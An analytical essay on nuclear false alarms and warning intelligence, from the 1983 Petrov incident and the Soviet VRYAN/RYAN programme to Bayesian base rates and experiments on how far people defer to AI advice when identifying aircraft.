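Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites reported the launch of an American ICBM, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system had rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflected off clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offered this as a guess, though a well-supported one. They calculated that the satellite, the sun and the American missile field in Montana were lined up at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight that looked like a missile's bright exhaust. The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same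 fields, so that at least one of the two satellites would always have a view free of reflections.

Petrov had other reasons for doubt besides the small size of the reported attack. Radar operators told him they had registered nothing, and he was suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly. Even so, he told the BBC that he had put the odds that the attack was real at 50–50.

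Accounts of what he did next conflict. The BBC first writes that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later that he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and that the General Staff may have received the warning automatically and been calling him for more information. He probably did report to his superiors, but told them it was a false alarm rather than an attack.

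It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though writers who use his case to defend human judgement often assume that he did. The BBC describes a protocol of retaliation, but Forden and colleagues consider the launch arrangements of the time unclear. Several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and there is good reason to think that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Much of Petrov's story depends on his own memory, so the evidence is thinner than for the false alarm of June 1980, which is documented in memoranda, a chronology and a Senate inquiry.

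### Why a good sensor can usually be wrong

American officers had a lot of experience with harmless detections. From January 1979 to June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. None of these detections was an attack, though some were of real missiles, such as the four that a Soviet submarine force launched for training in March 1980.

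The base rate, meaning how probable an attack was before the warning arrived, therefore matters as much as the quality of the sensor. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | warning) = P(warning | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(warning)

The left side of the equation is the probability of an attack given a warning, which is what the officer wants to know. The right side contains the probability that an attack would set off the warning, the base rate of attacks, and the overall probability of a warning, whether from an attack or a false alarm. People often confuse the probability of an attack given a warning with the probability of a warning given an attack. If a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, that does not mean its warnings are 99 per cent likely to be true.

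Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 hours without one, or about once in eleven years. Suppose also that in a quiet period the chance of an attack beginning in a given hour is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million such hours there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. A warning would therefore be right about 1 per cent of the time.

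In a severe crisis the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 10,000 per hour. Ten million such hours would contain 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and still give only about 100 false alarms, so a warning from the same sensor would now be right about 91 per cent of the time.

The table adds a second sensor with the same error rates. All the figures are invented, and the counts are for 10 million hours.

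| Situation | Attacks giving this result | False alarms giving this result | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, one sensor warns | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Severe crisis, one sensor warns | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| Quiet period, both warn, errors independent | 0.98 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Quiet period, both warn, second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 0.98 | 50 | 2% |
| Quiet period, both warn, second repeats 1 in 100 of the first's false alarms | 0.98 | 1 | about 50% |
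| Severe crisis, first warns, second detects nothing | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |

If the two sensors' errors are independent, a false alarm in the first does not make one in the second more likely. Confirmation by the second sensor then raises the probability that a quiet-period warning is real from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, confirmation raises the probability only to about 2 per cent. Even if it repeats just one false alarm in a hundred, the probability rises only to about 50 per cent.

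The last row shows that a warning is much less likely to be right if a second sensor detects nothing. In the severe crisis, the probability falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent. This calculation assumes that the second sensor is working and that the missiles would be within its view. Radar can't be used to disprove a satellite warning in the minutes before an ICBM would come into range, and waiting for radar carries its own risk.

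The base rate is the least certain number in this calculation. Nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to calculate an hourly chance, so 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 are both guesses, and reasonable officers could disagree by a factor of ten or more. Such a disagreement can completely change the conclusion drawn from one sensor, but it matters much less when two independent sensors agree. Even if the quiet-period chance were ten times lower, the joint warning would still be right about 99 per cent of the time.

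### What makes a second source independent

The American rule that a physically different sensor must confirm a warning makes sense because such sensors tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor, but radar will detect no missile there. A radar echo from the moon can be mistaken for a missile, but satellites will detect no launch.

Checking a warning with a sensor that uses different physics helps only if that sensor makes different errors. The extra Soviet satellite apparently also detected infrared light, but from an angle at which the same cloud would not reflect the sun toward it. It therefore protected well against the suspected cause of the 1983 false alarm, but it might not have helped at all if the mistake had been in software that both satellites shared.

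Separate sensors do not provide independent confirmation if their data later pass through the same equipment. In June 1980 the false reports of missiles came from the equipment that sent out NORAD's conclusions after the sensor data had been analysed. An officer who saw "satellite: 200" and "radar: 200" on a screen fed by that equipment would have had only one source, though it looked like two. SAC's officers could check the warning because a line carried sensor data to their own display without passing through NORAD's message equipment.

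The 1979 alarm shows the same problem at an earlier stage. A simulated attack can include the satellite detections and matching radar tracks that a real one would produce. If the simulation enters the computer that combines the data, an officer cannot confirm the attack by checking that the two agree. Somebody has to ask a satellite ground station or radar site what it is detecting, through a channel the simulation has not reached.

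### What machine learning could improve

In 1980, the system's software already compared the infrared signatures that its satellites observed with those of earlier Soviet launches. Hart and Goldwater described the difficulty of setting a threshold that would catch every launch without overwhelming operators with irrelevant detections. Machine learning offers another way to set that threshold. The software adjusts itself to examples of missiles and of other things that resemble them, rather than relying only on rules that engineers write.

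In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is probably a missile. It is meant to reduce false missile tracks so that operators can concentrate on credible ones.

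In the invented example, software that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and kept every real detection would raise the quiet-period figure from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Officers would face far fewer alarms, but the gain would be much smaller than that from an independent second sensor. In practice, the software might also discard some real missiles, so a claim that it halves false tracks means little without the number of launches it misses.

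Agahi also sees a use for AI in spotting faulty equipment from unusual patterns in sensor readings, which might catch a sensor that has begun to drift or report impossible values. However, NORAD dealt with the error of June 1980 without AI, by adding ordinary programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it. In 1983 the satellite may have been working exactly as designed, because it detected real light that the system then misidentified.

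In a more ambitious American effort, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has been examining how AI could analyse satellite, radar and other intelligence data together. Agahi reports that the unit has announced plans for technology to find connections that human analysts might miss. This could help an officer who has to compare several screens in three minutes, but it could also make the comparison less useful, because the sources would be less independent. If the program's conclusion already uses the radar data, an officer who treats the radar as confirmation of it is counting the same evidence twice.

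### What machine learning makes harder to check

Scharre objected that no data from a nuclear war exist, so engineers would have to use simulations to train a system to recognise hundreds of missiles at once. A model may learn features of the simulator that a real attack would not have. Tests built with the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the model would do well in them. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks could also fail together, even if one used infrared data and the other radar.

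A warning model may also have to work in conditions that are missing from its training data. The alignment that Forden and colleagues suspect behind the 1983 false alarm occurs only near the equinox, at particular times of day and with certain clouds, so a few months of training data might not include it. Engineers could add such reflections to the data once they knew about them, and Forden and colleagues credit Russia with a valuable collection of natural phenomena, gathered over more than fifteen years. But the system also has to handle the first reflection of this kind, before engineers have any record of it.

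An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. It might send false signals until officers stop believing the warnings, and then attack. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern in 1980, asking whether the officers who had handled the false data so well could have recognised a real attack that followed it. An enemy that understood a learned filter might instead try to make real missiles look like the objects the filter removes. Training officers to expect deception is only a partial answer because, as Podvig points out, it can affect their judgement. An officer who suspects that a strange display is the start of an attack may hesitate to dismiss an ordinary fault.

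Confidence scores can be the most misleading part of the output because they look like the probability that Bayes' rule would give. To test a score of 95 per cent, an engineer gathers many cases in which the system gave about that score and counts how often it was right. Engineers can do this for the question "is this a missile?" because there are plenty of launches to test on, but not for the question "is this an attack?", because there are no positive cases to count.

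The score also depends on the mixture of examples used in training. In another invented case, engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new signal a score of 99.9 per cent, or odds of 999 to 1. Even if the score is accurate for that mixture, it applies only if an attack was as likely as not before the signal arrived. In a quiet hour with a base rate of 1 in 10 million, the same evidence implies a chance of about 1 in 10,000. An officer who read the score as the actual chance of an attack would overestimate the danger by a factor of about 10,000.

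False-alarm rates are easier to test, but the testing takes a long time. Suppose false alarms occur at random and a contractor claims that its system produces fewer than one per 100,000 hours. To support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, a single system would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a false alarm. Engineers can shorten the test by running copies of the system on data from several sensors or by replaying old recordings, as long as the data include the conditions the system will meet. They would have to repeat at least some of the testing after every major software update.

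An officer using an AI warning system would want to know what its score measures, which sensors it draws on and what base rate it assumes. The officer would also need a display fed directly by a sensor the system did not use.

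## Checking a machine's estimate of an enemy's intentions

Analysts have to infer a government's intentions from what it says, does and owns, because no second sensor can confirm that it means to attack.

There are hardly any past cases to learn from, because no state has launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival. Governments also keep their motives secret. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an academic article, gives this as one reason deterrence can fail even between rational opponents, since neither can see the other's resolve and each may gain by misrepresenting its own. An honest signal can also mislead. If a state repeats its promise to defend an ally, the ally may feel less safe, because it concludes the danger must be greater than it had thought.

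A government may also change its behaviour because a rival is watching. If it learns which of its habits the rival treats as signs of war, it can hide or stage them. The rival's precautions may alarm it into taking its own.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to overcome these difficulties with a computer model and a worldwide network of agents. The effort is known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

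### A score for Soviet strength

The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model, which it called VRYAN (for "surprise nuclear missile attack"), in a top-secret review, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The National Security Archive (2015) published the review after a 12-year fight for its release.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer model called VRYAN in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without such a model. VRYAN's database held 40,000 weighted items on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied classified figures on the budget, the workforce, natural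 resources and currency reserves. The software used this data to calculate Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and the Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, fixed at this value |
| 70 | A desirable margin of Soviet safety |
| 60 | The Soviet Union is safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score in 1984 |
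| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

These details are second-hand. The Board qualified many of them with "reportedly", and censors removed many of its sources from the released text. One passage mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the words before it are missing. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

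VRYAN measured strength, and KGB analysts inferred intention from it by assuming that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became decisively superior. Someone could accept all 40,000 items and still reject that assumption, since the United States did not use atomic bombs against the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had them. The threshold of 40 had no firmer basis, because there was no earlier attack to fit it to. The factors that decide a long industrial war, such as the size of the workforce, may also have little bearing on whether a president would order a sudden strike.

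Better data would not have solved this problem, because the score could have been roughly right about Soviet weakness while the conclusion about American intentions was wrong. The Board thought an accurate model of the nuclear balance would have shown that the Soviet Union was highly vulnerable. In American simulations meant to approximate VRYAN, Soviet forces caught by surprise could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed.

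### The signs that agents had to report

The other half of RYAN relied on people. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war, and he made strategic military intelligence the agency's top collection priority. A special institute had until November to decide what agents should look for. It asked for more time but was refused, and some field officers thought the requirements were poor as a result.

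In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a telegram with a standing assignment to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear attack. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, calls the telegram the most comprehensive account of the operation. According to the Board, Moscow expected only seven to ten days between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

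A later list survives in an East German copy, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). Some of its entries would be alarming in any circumstances, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage. Others are much weaker:

- an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House
- senior officials turning down receptions, or several of them leaving a dinner early
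- former presidents arriving in Washington
- the president meeting journalists less often
- troops staying in training areas "under the pretext to conduct exercises"

A sign is evidence of an attack only if it is more likely before an attack than at other times. A plan for nuclear war could fill the White House car park, but a hostage crisis could fill it just as well. Signs with a common cause, like sensors with a shared fault, add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose an agent reports ten signs, each three times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. If any emergency in Washington produces all ten, they multiply the odds by only about 3.

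In August 1984 Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, explained its list of signs of a nuclear attack to East German colleagues. According to Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, he warned them not to be misled by a large number of indicators. About a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might produce few of the listed signs. He wanted the list to include only preparations essential to an attack.

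Under this rule, an attack is less likely if reliable observers see no trace of an indispensable preparation. But the rule does not exclude signs that also appear in ordinary crises, so seeing those signs does not show that an attack is coming. Very few preparations were indispensable, because some missiles were always ready to fire. Shapkin preferred to obtain the enemy's documents and to use the list where agents could not get them.

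### How fear and reports fed each other

Soviet leaders already expected an attack, and this determined what the agents looked for. The political part of the KGB list includes only signs that an attack is coming, with no evidence against one, such as a president leaving on a long holiday.

According to the Board, none of the London officers working on RYAN believed a surprise attack was imminent. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. The officers kept sending whatever they could find, although the station often missed its fortnightly deadline and Moscow had to remind it.

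In March 1984 the station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. It forwarded the story as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. By custom such cables did not name specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could have taken the newspaper story for secret intelligence. Moscow had also asked about blood drives, so the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow singled out that report for praise.

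The Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' concern produced more reports, which increased their concern. The Board also said that even trivial items entered the database, though it did not show that they changed the monthly score. The agents' private doubts never entered the cycle because the reporting system had no place for them.

American deception may have made matters worse. The FBI told the Board that in some double-agent operations American agencies had passed on material that Soviet analysts could interpret as a sign of plans for a pre-emptive attack. The Americans who chose the material presumably had other purposes, but people looking for preparations to attack could easily have fitted it in with the other evidence they had.

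### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise tested new procedures, and its scenario took NATO forces from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases and to look for signs of an attack.

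By then Soviet forces had already reacted. The Board reported that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November Soviet commanders grounded all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The grounding began before Moscow sent its telegram, so the agents' answers cannot have caused the alert.

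People have disagreed ever since about how dangerous this was. In May and August 1984 American intelligence agencies told President Reagan they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board, however, had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found it hard to tell how much. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. American intelligence agencies had detected none of the large-scale mobilisation that planners expected before a Soviet attack, but the Board doubted that the agencies would have seen all the signs.

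Some historians, quoted by the National Security Archive, have dismissed research on the war scare as an "echo chamber" that relies on the same scanty evidence. Reagan asked whether the Soviets were "huffing and puffing" or really afraid, and the Archive concluded that both were true. Reagan thought that "maybe they are scared of us", according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2013). Other accounts go further. *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, published in The Strategist, places the world on the edge of a "nuclear abyss" in 1983. Kennedy (2025), in *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines*, told a conference on deterrence that the exercise was "nearly misread as a first strike" and did not mention the dispute.

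There is good evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an attack and that parts of the air force went on alert, but much weaker evidence that the Soviet Union nearly launched its missiles. The Board noted that Moscow ordered many of its preparations in secret. The secrecy is consistent with a plan to strike first, but also with a wish to be able to retaliate without provoking the attack Moscow feared. American analysts therefore had the same difficulty interpreting Soviet alerts that Soviet analysts had interpreting Able Archer.

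### Jervis on misperception

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information into beliefs they already hold, so an ambiguous event tends to strengthen whatever view the observer started with. He did not think this was always irrational, since someone who gave up a well-founded belief whenever a report seemed to conflict with it could never hold one. The mistake is to overlook that the same event would fit a different belief equally well. For example, a blood drive is consistent with both preparations for war and a hospital running short of blood.

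Jervis also found that leaders tend to see another government's behaviour as more coordinated than it is. In 1980 Mikhail Suslov, one of the most senior Politburo members, saw a "profound interconnection" between China's attack on Vietnam, NATO's missile decisions and the arming of rebels in Afghanistan. In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. According to press reports that the Board cites, Soviet officials concluded that Washington had engineered the incident to make sure its new missiles went to Europe.

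Leaders can also give too much weight to dramatic events in their past. The Soviet marshals had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and in 1984 one of them, Sergei Akhromeyev, reportedly compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before it. The marshals had so few cases to learn from that this one strongly influenced their thinking.

Another of Jervis's points applies better to Washington. People who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume others know it too. The Board accused American analysts of "mirror-imaging," a similar error in which they assumed that the Soviets thought as they did. The analysts had very little intelligence on what Soviet leaders believed, but they wrote about it with confidence and explained away the facts that did not fit.

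Jervis contrasted two explanations of how conflicts grow. In one, an aggressor attacks because its opponent looks weak, so firmness keeps the peace. In the other, two frightened states arm to protect themselves and each takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility, so firmness makes things worse. A new missile in Europe fits either explanation. VRYAN allowed for only the first, because its designers assumed that weakness invites attack. A falling score could therefore be a reason to build more weapons or strike first, but never to reassure the United States.

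### Russian and Western ideas of deterrence

Two governments may also misread each other because they mean different things by deterrence. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, compares the English word with the Russian *sderzhivanie*, which is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In the Western idea, a state threatens to respond if the other side attacks. In the Russian idea, the state also takes active measures in peacetime, some of them non-military, to limit what an opponent does, and deliberately leaves the opponent unsure when Russia would escalate. Zatsepina argues that an AI system built on one of these ideas may misinterpret signals based on the other, and that its speed and opacity would make the mistake harder to catch.

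If Russia moved nuclear-capable missiles toward a border to make NATO hold back in a dispute, a program based on the Western idea might classify the move as the first step of an attack. A Russian program might make the opposite mistake and take a NATO force's inactivity for a lack of resolve.

Zatsepina's argument is conceptual and rests on Russian doctrine, leaders' statements and other scholars' work. She makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions, and her argument doesn't establish whether any deployed system makes this mistake, or how often. She does show some Russian interest in using AI for this purpose, quoting Defence Ministry researchers who in 2021 wanted AI to analyse the "geopolitical and military situation" for decisions on nuclear use, with officials keeping the final say.

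RYAN provides some historical support for her concern. Soviet exercises always showed NATO attacking out of a large training manoeuvre, and according to the Board, Soviet war plans had long included a pre-emptive attack on NATO in that scenario. It was therefore natural for the KGB to list exercises as a possible pretext. But designers who know about a difference in doctrine can allow for it. A program that interpreted each Russian move under both ideas of deterrence might do better than an analyst who had learned only one.

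### The case for more data and more hypotheses

Some researchers think AI could make these misreadings less likely. Zatsepina summarises several of them, including Holmes and Wheeler, who propose that AI could suggest a broader range of scenarios and help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines. She replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals rarely have. This is a good objection to a system that two rivals would share, but it is less convincing against a tool that one government uses to question its own beliefs, since that requires no trust from the other side.

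A program of this kind could have helped with RYAN by tracing a cable "of strategic importance" back to a newspaper, or by counting how often the White House car park was full in a quiet month. It could also have kept several explanations open, as the Board thought American analysts should have done in 1984. The Board listed three: Soviet leaders were spreading propaganda to slow the American build-up, they were exaggerating the threat because of troubles at home, or they really feared a first strike. It wanted a rough probability for each, and a separate estimate of the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. Even if real fear had seemed the least likely explanation, wrongly dismissing it could have led the United States to hold a provocative exercise while Soviet leaders feared an attack.

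Analysts using the Board's method also need to estimate the harm of wrongly accepting an explanation and acting on it. Weighing only the risk of wrongly rejecting an explanation would have made RYAN look sensible in Moscow, where wrongly rejecting the idea of an American attack risked national destruction. Toning down an exercise because of a mistaken belief does little harm, but a pre-emptive strike based on one starts a nuclear war.

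More data help only if they can distinguish between the explanations. VRYAN already had 40,000 items, and another 40,000 on Soviet industry would probably not have revealed what Reagan intended. Leaders also have to want to hear alternative explanations. The Board expected estimates to improve only if policymakers insisted on it. Andropov had told his officers what to look for, and he might have given a program the same instructions.

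### What a planner should ask

A planner who receives an estimate that an enemy intends to attack should ask which assumption the estimate depends on most. The system's designers can find out by changing one assumption at a time and rerunning the system. If VRYAN's designers had dropped the premise that superiority leads to attack, the Soviet score would still have been 45, but it would no longer have been a warning. A learned model's assumption may be hidden in the choice of training examples, so its designers would have to retrain it on different ones.

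Before the next reports arrive, the planner should also find out from the designers what would lower the estimate. In 1983, a panel that reviewed earlier American intelligence failures recommended that every estimate list future developments that could change its conclusions. The Board found that the 1984 estimates listed almost none. If RYAN counted a full White House car park as evidence that an attack was coming, it should have counted an empty one as evidence against it. If the designers cannot name any observation that would reduce the figure, the planner has no reason to be alarmed when it rises.

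A final check is whether anyone has scored the system's estimates against what happened. Suppose a program had estimated a 20 per cent chance of an American attack in every fortnight for two years. If those estimates had been right, the chance of no attack in 52 fortnights would have been 0.8 to the power of 52, or about 1 in 110,000, so two years without an attack would have discredited the program. If the estimate had been 1 per cent each time, the chance of two quiet years would have been 59 per cent, and the planner would have learned very little from them. The program's defenders could also claim that Soviet readiness had deterred the attack, unless they had said in advance what they would expect to see in that case.

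Soviet leaders were slow to take the absence of an attack into account. They had expected one for more than two years before their fear began to fade in late 1984, and the Board thought that leadership changes and economic problems may have contributed. By early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat seriously, but work on RYAN continued. In May 1986 the East German Stasi was still reporting on its progress, in *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), and in 1989 RYAN still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities.

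Testers can score some narrower predictions much sooner, such as whether a government will recall its ambassador or disperse its mobile missiles within a week. Success would show that a system can predict how that government behaves in ordinary disputes, but not that it could recognise a decision to wage nuclear war. Testers can also use old crises whose archives are now open, and give the system only what analysts knew at the time. A model trained on history books may have learned how those crises ended, so testers would need cases that were not in its training data.

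## How far people defer to machine advice

Checks on a machine's output help only if people carry them out, and someone who already believes the output may skip them. Researchers have tried to measure how readily people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. They have tested members of the public, cadets and senior officers on courses, using tasks much simpler than judging a nuclear warning.

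### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, the United States, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they included only people living in cities.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In each of these ten rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed team member, and could then keep or change their answer.

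The advice varied at random in three ways. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth offered no advice and no chance to change the answer. Because right and wrong advice were equally likely, even the extensively tested adviser was right only half the time.

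Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the adviser was a human analyst who had finished testing. When testing was unfinished, they changed it more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished program to a half-trained person. These differences were small. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, and a harder picture raised it by about three and a half.

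The 23 per cent figure measures reliance, not the rate of automation bias, because it includes people who dropped a wrong answer to follow correct advice. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser that has been tested.

### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. To test this, they scored each participant from 0 to 1 on an index combining familiarity with AI, experience using it and knowledge of how it works.

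In their model, people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale.

The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. Judging from the published coefficients, the 16 per cent is the estimate for a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At 0.9 the same equation gives about 19 per cent, which is nearly the starting level. Very few participants scored close to 0.9. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study therefore provides little evidence about real experts.

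Horowitz and Kahn describe the people at the bottom of the scale as slightly averse to algorithms. These people were reluctant to use the AI's advice, but that would be a fault only if the advice had deserved more attention. It was right half the time, which made it no better a guide than their own eyes, so those who ignored it lost nothing on average.

Horowitz and Kahn also report a less prominent result that is more useful to a planner. Among people who had done badly during practice, they looked at changes from a wrong answer to a right one or from a right answer to a wrong one. About half of these changes were improvements for people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This comes closer to measuring calibrated trust because it separates good changes from bad ones. The result is only a correlation, and people who know about AI may also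 be more careful with pictures of aircraft.

The more trusting half of participants changed their answers substantially more often when the AI had been tested. Those who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether it had been tested. A planner who distrusts all such systems may therefore ignore the test results that should decide whether to rely on a particular one.

### West Point cadets and the public

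For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The test for automation bias used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Anyone who switched to a wrong answer in these rounds did so with contrary evidence on the screen, which fits the narrow meaning of automation bias well.

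| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer after right advice, as a share of all the rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
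| Switched to the right answer, as a share of rounds with right advice (estimate) | about 10% | about 11% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These rates are more meaningful than those for all rounds, which include rounds where the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake.

The result for right advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues label every failure to switch after right advice "algorithm aversion", and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. However, the number of rounds is what we would expect if they counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant's first answer was already right. Those participants kept their answers because they agreed with the AI. The 45 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure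 of aversion. It also could not have gone much above 50 per cent, because only about half the rounds had right advice.

The estimates in the last row of the table are based on the assumption that exactly half the rounds carried correct advice, and a slightly uneven split would change them by several points. They also don't account for the cadets being better at the task and so needing correction less often. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the cadets accepted correct advice in very roughly half of the cases where they had started out wrong, and the public in about a fifth. These figures are guesses that depend on both assumptions, but they suggest the cadets may have been better at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

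Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as having finished testing and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and in ordinary life it would be sensible to trust a tested adviser more. In this experiment, though, the description had no connection with how often the adviser was right, and a false description would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

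The cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings would not have revealed that one group followed the AI's mistakes twice as often as the other.

It is much less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think that military training and West Point's teaching about AI probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those the course director emailed. They were mostly men and all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. They also took the test three years after the comparison group, when chatbots had become familiar. In the combined sample, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice after adjusting for the other differences. If knowledge of AI were the main reason the cadets did better,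 those people should have been less likely to follow it.

The paper also gives two sets of overall switching rates. The rates are 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets in its summary tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 per cent in its text. The public's rate is well above the cadets' in both sets, so that difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

### What senior officers say they would trust

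It will be decades before any of the cadets advises a president. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers much closer to that position, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most of them were between 36 and 55, and the armed forces choose their generals and admirals from this group.

Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful opponent. Nine features of the technology and its results varied at random, and each officer rated nine versions. The ratings ran from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

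| Feature | Officers' stated trust |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 at maximum, 0.62 at substantial, 0.59 at moderate |
| Purpose | 0.68 for collecting intelligence, 0.66 for protection; lower for strikes |
| Human oversight | 0.68 when people and machine share control, 0.59 when the machine is fully autonomous |
| Regulation | 0.67 under international rules, 0.66 under American rules; lower with none |
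| Civilian deaths | 0.47 at the highest number |
| Soldiers saved | 0.58 at the lowest number |
| Contribution to the mission | 0.67 when high |
| Platform (ground, air or space) | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | No clear effect |

Precision made a reliable but modest difference. Trust differed by 0.11 between moderate and maximum precision, less than half a step on the original five-point scale. Raising the number of civilian deaths from the lowest level to the highest cut trust by 0.31, more than a full step.

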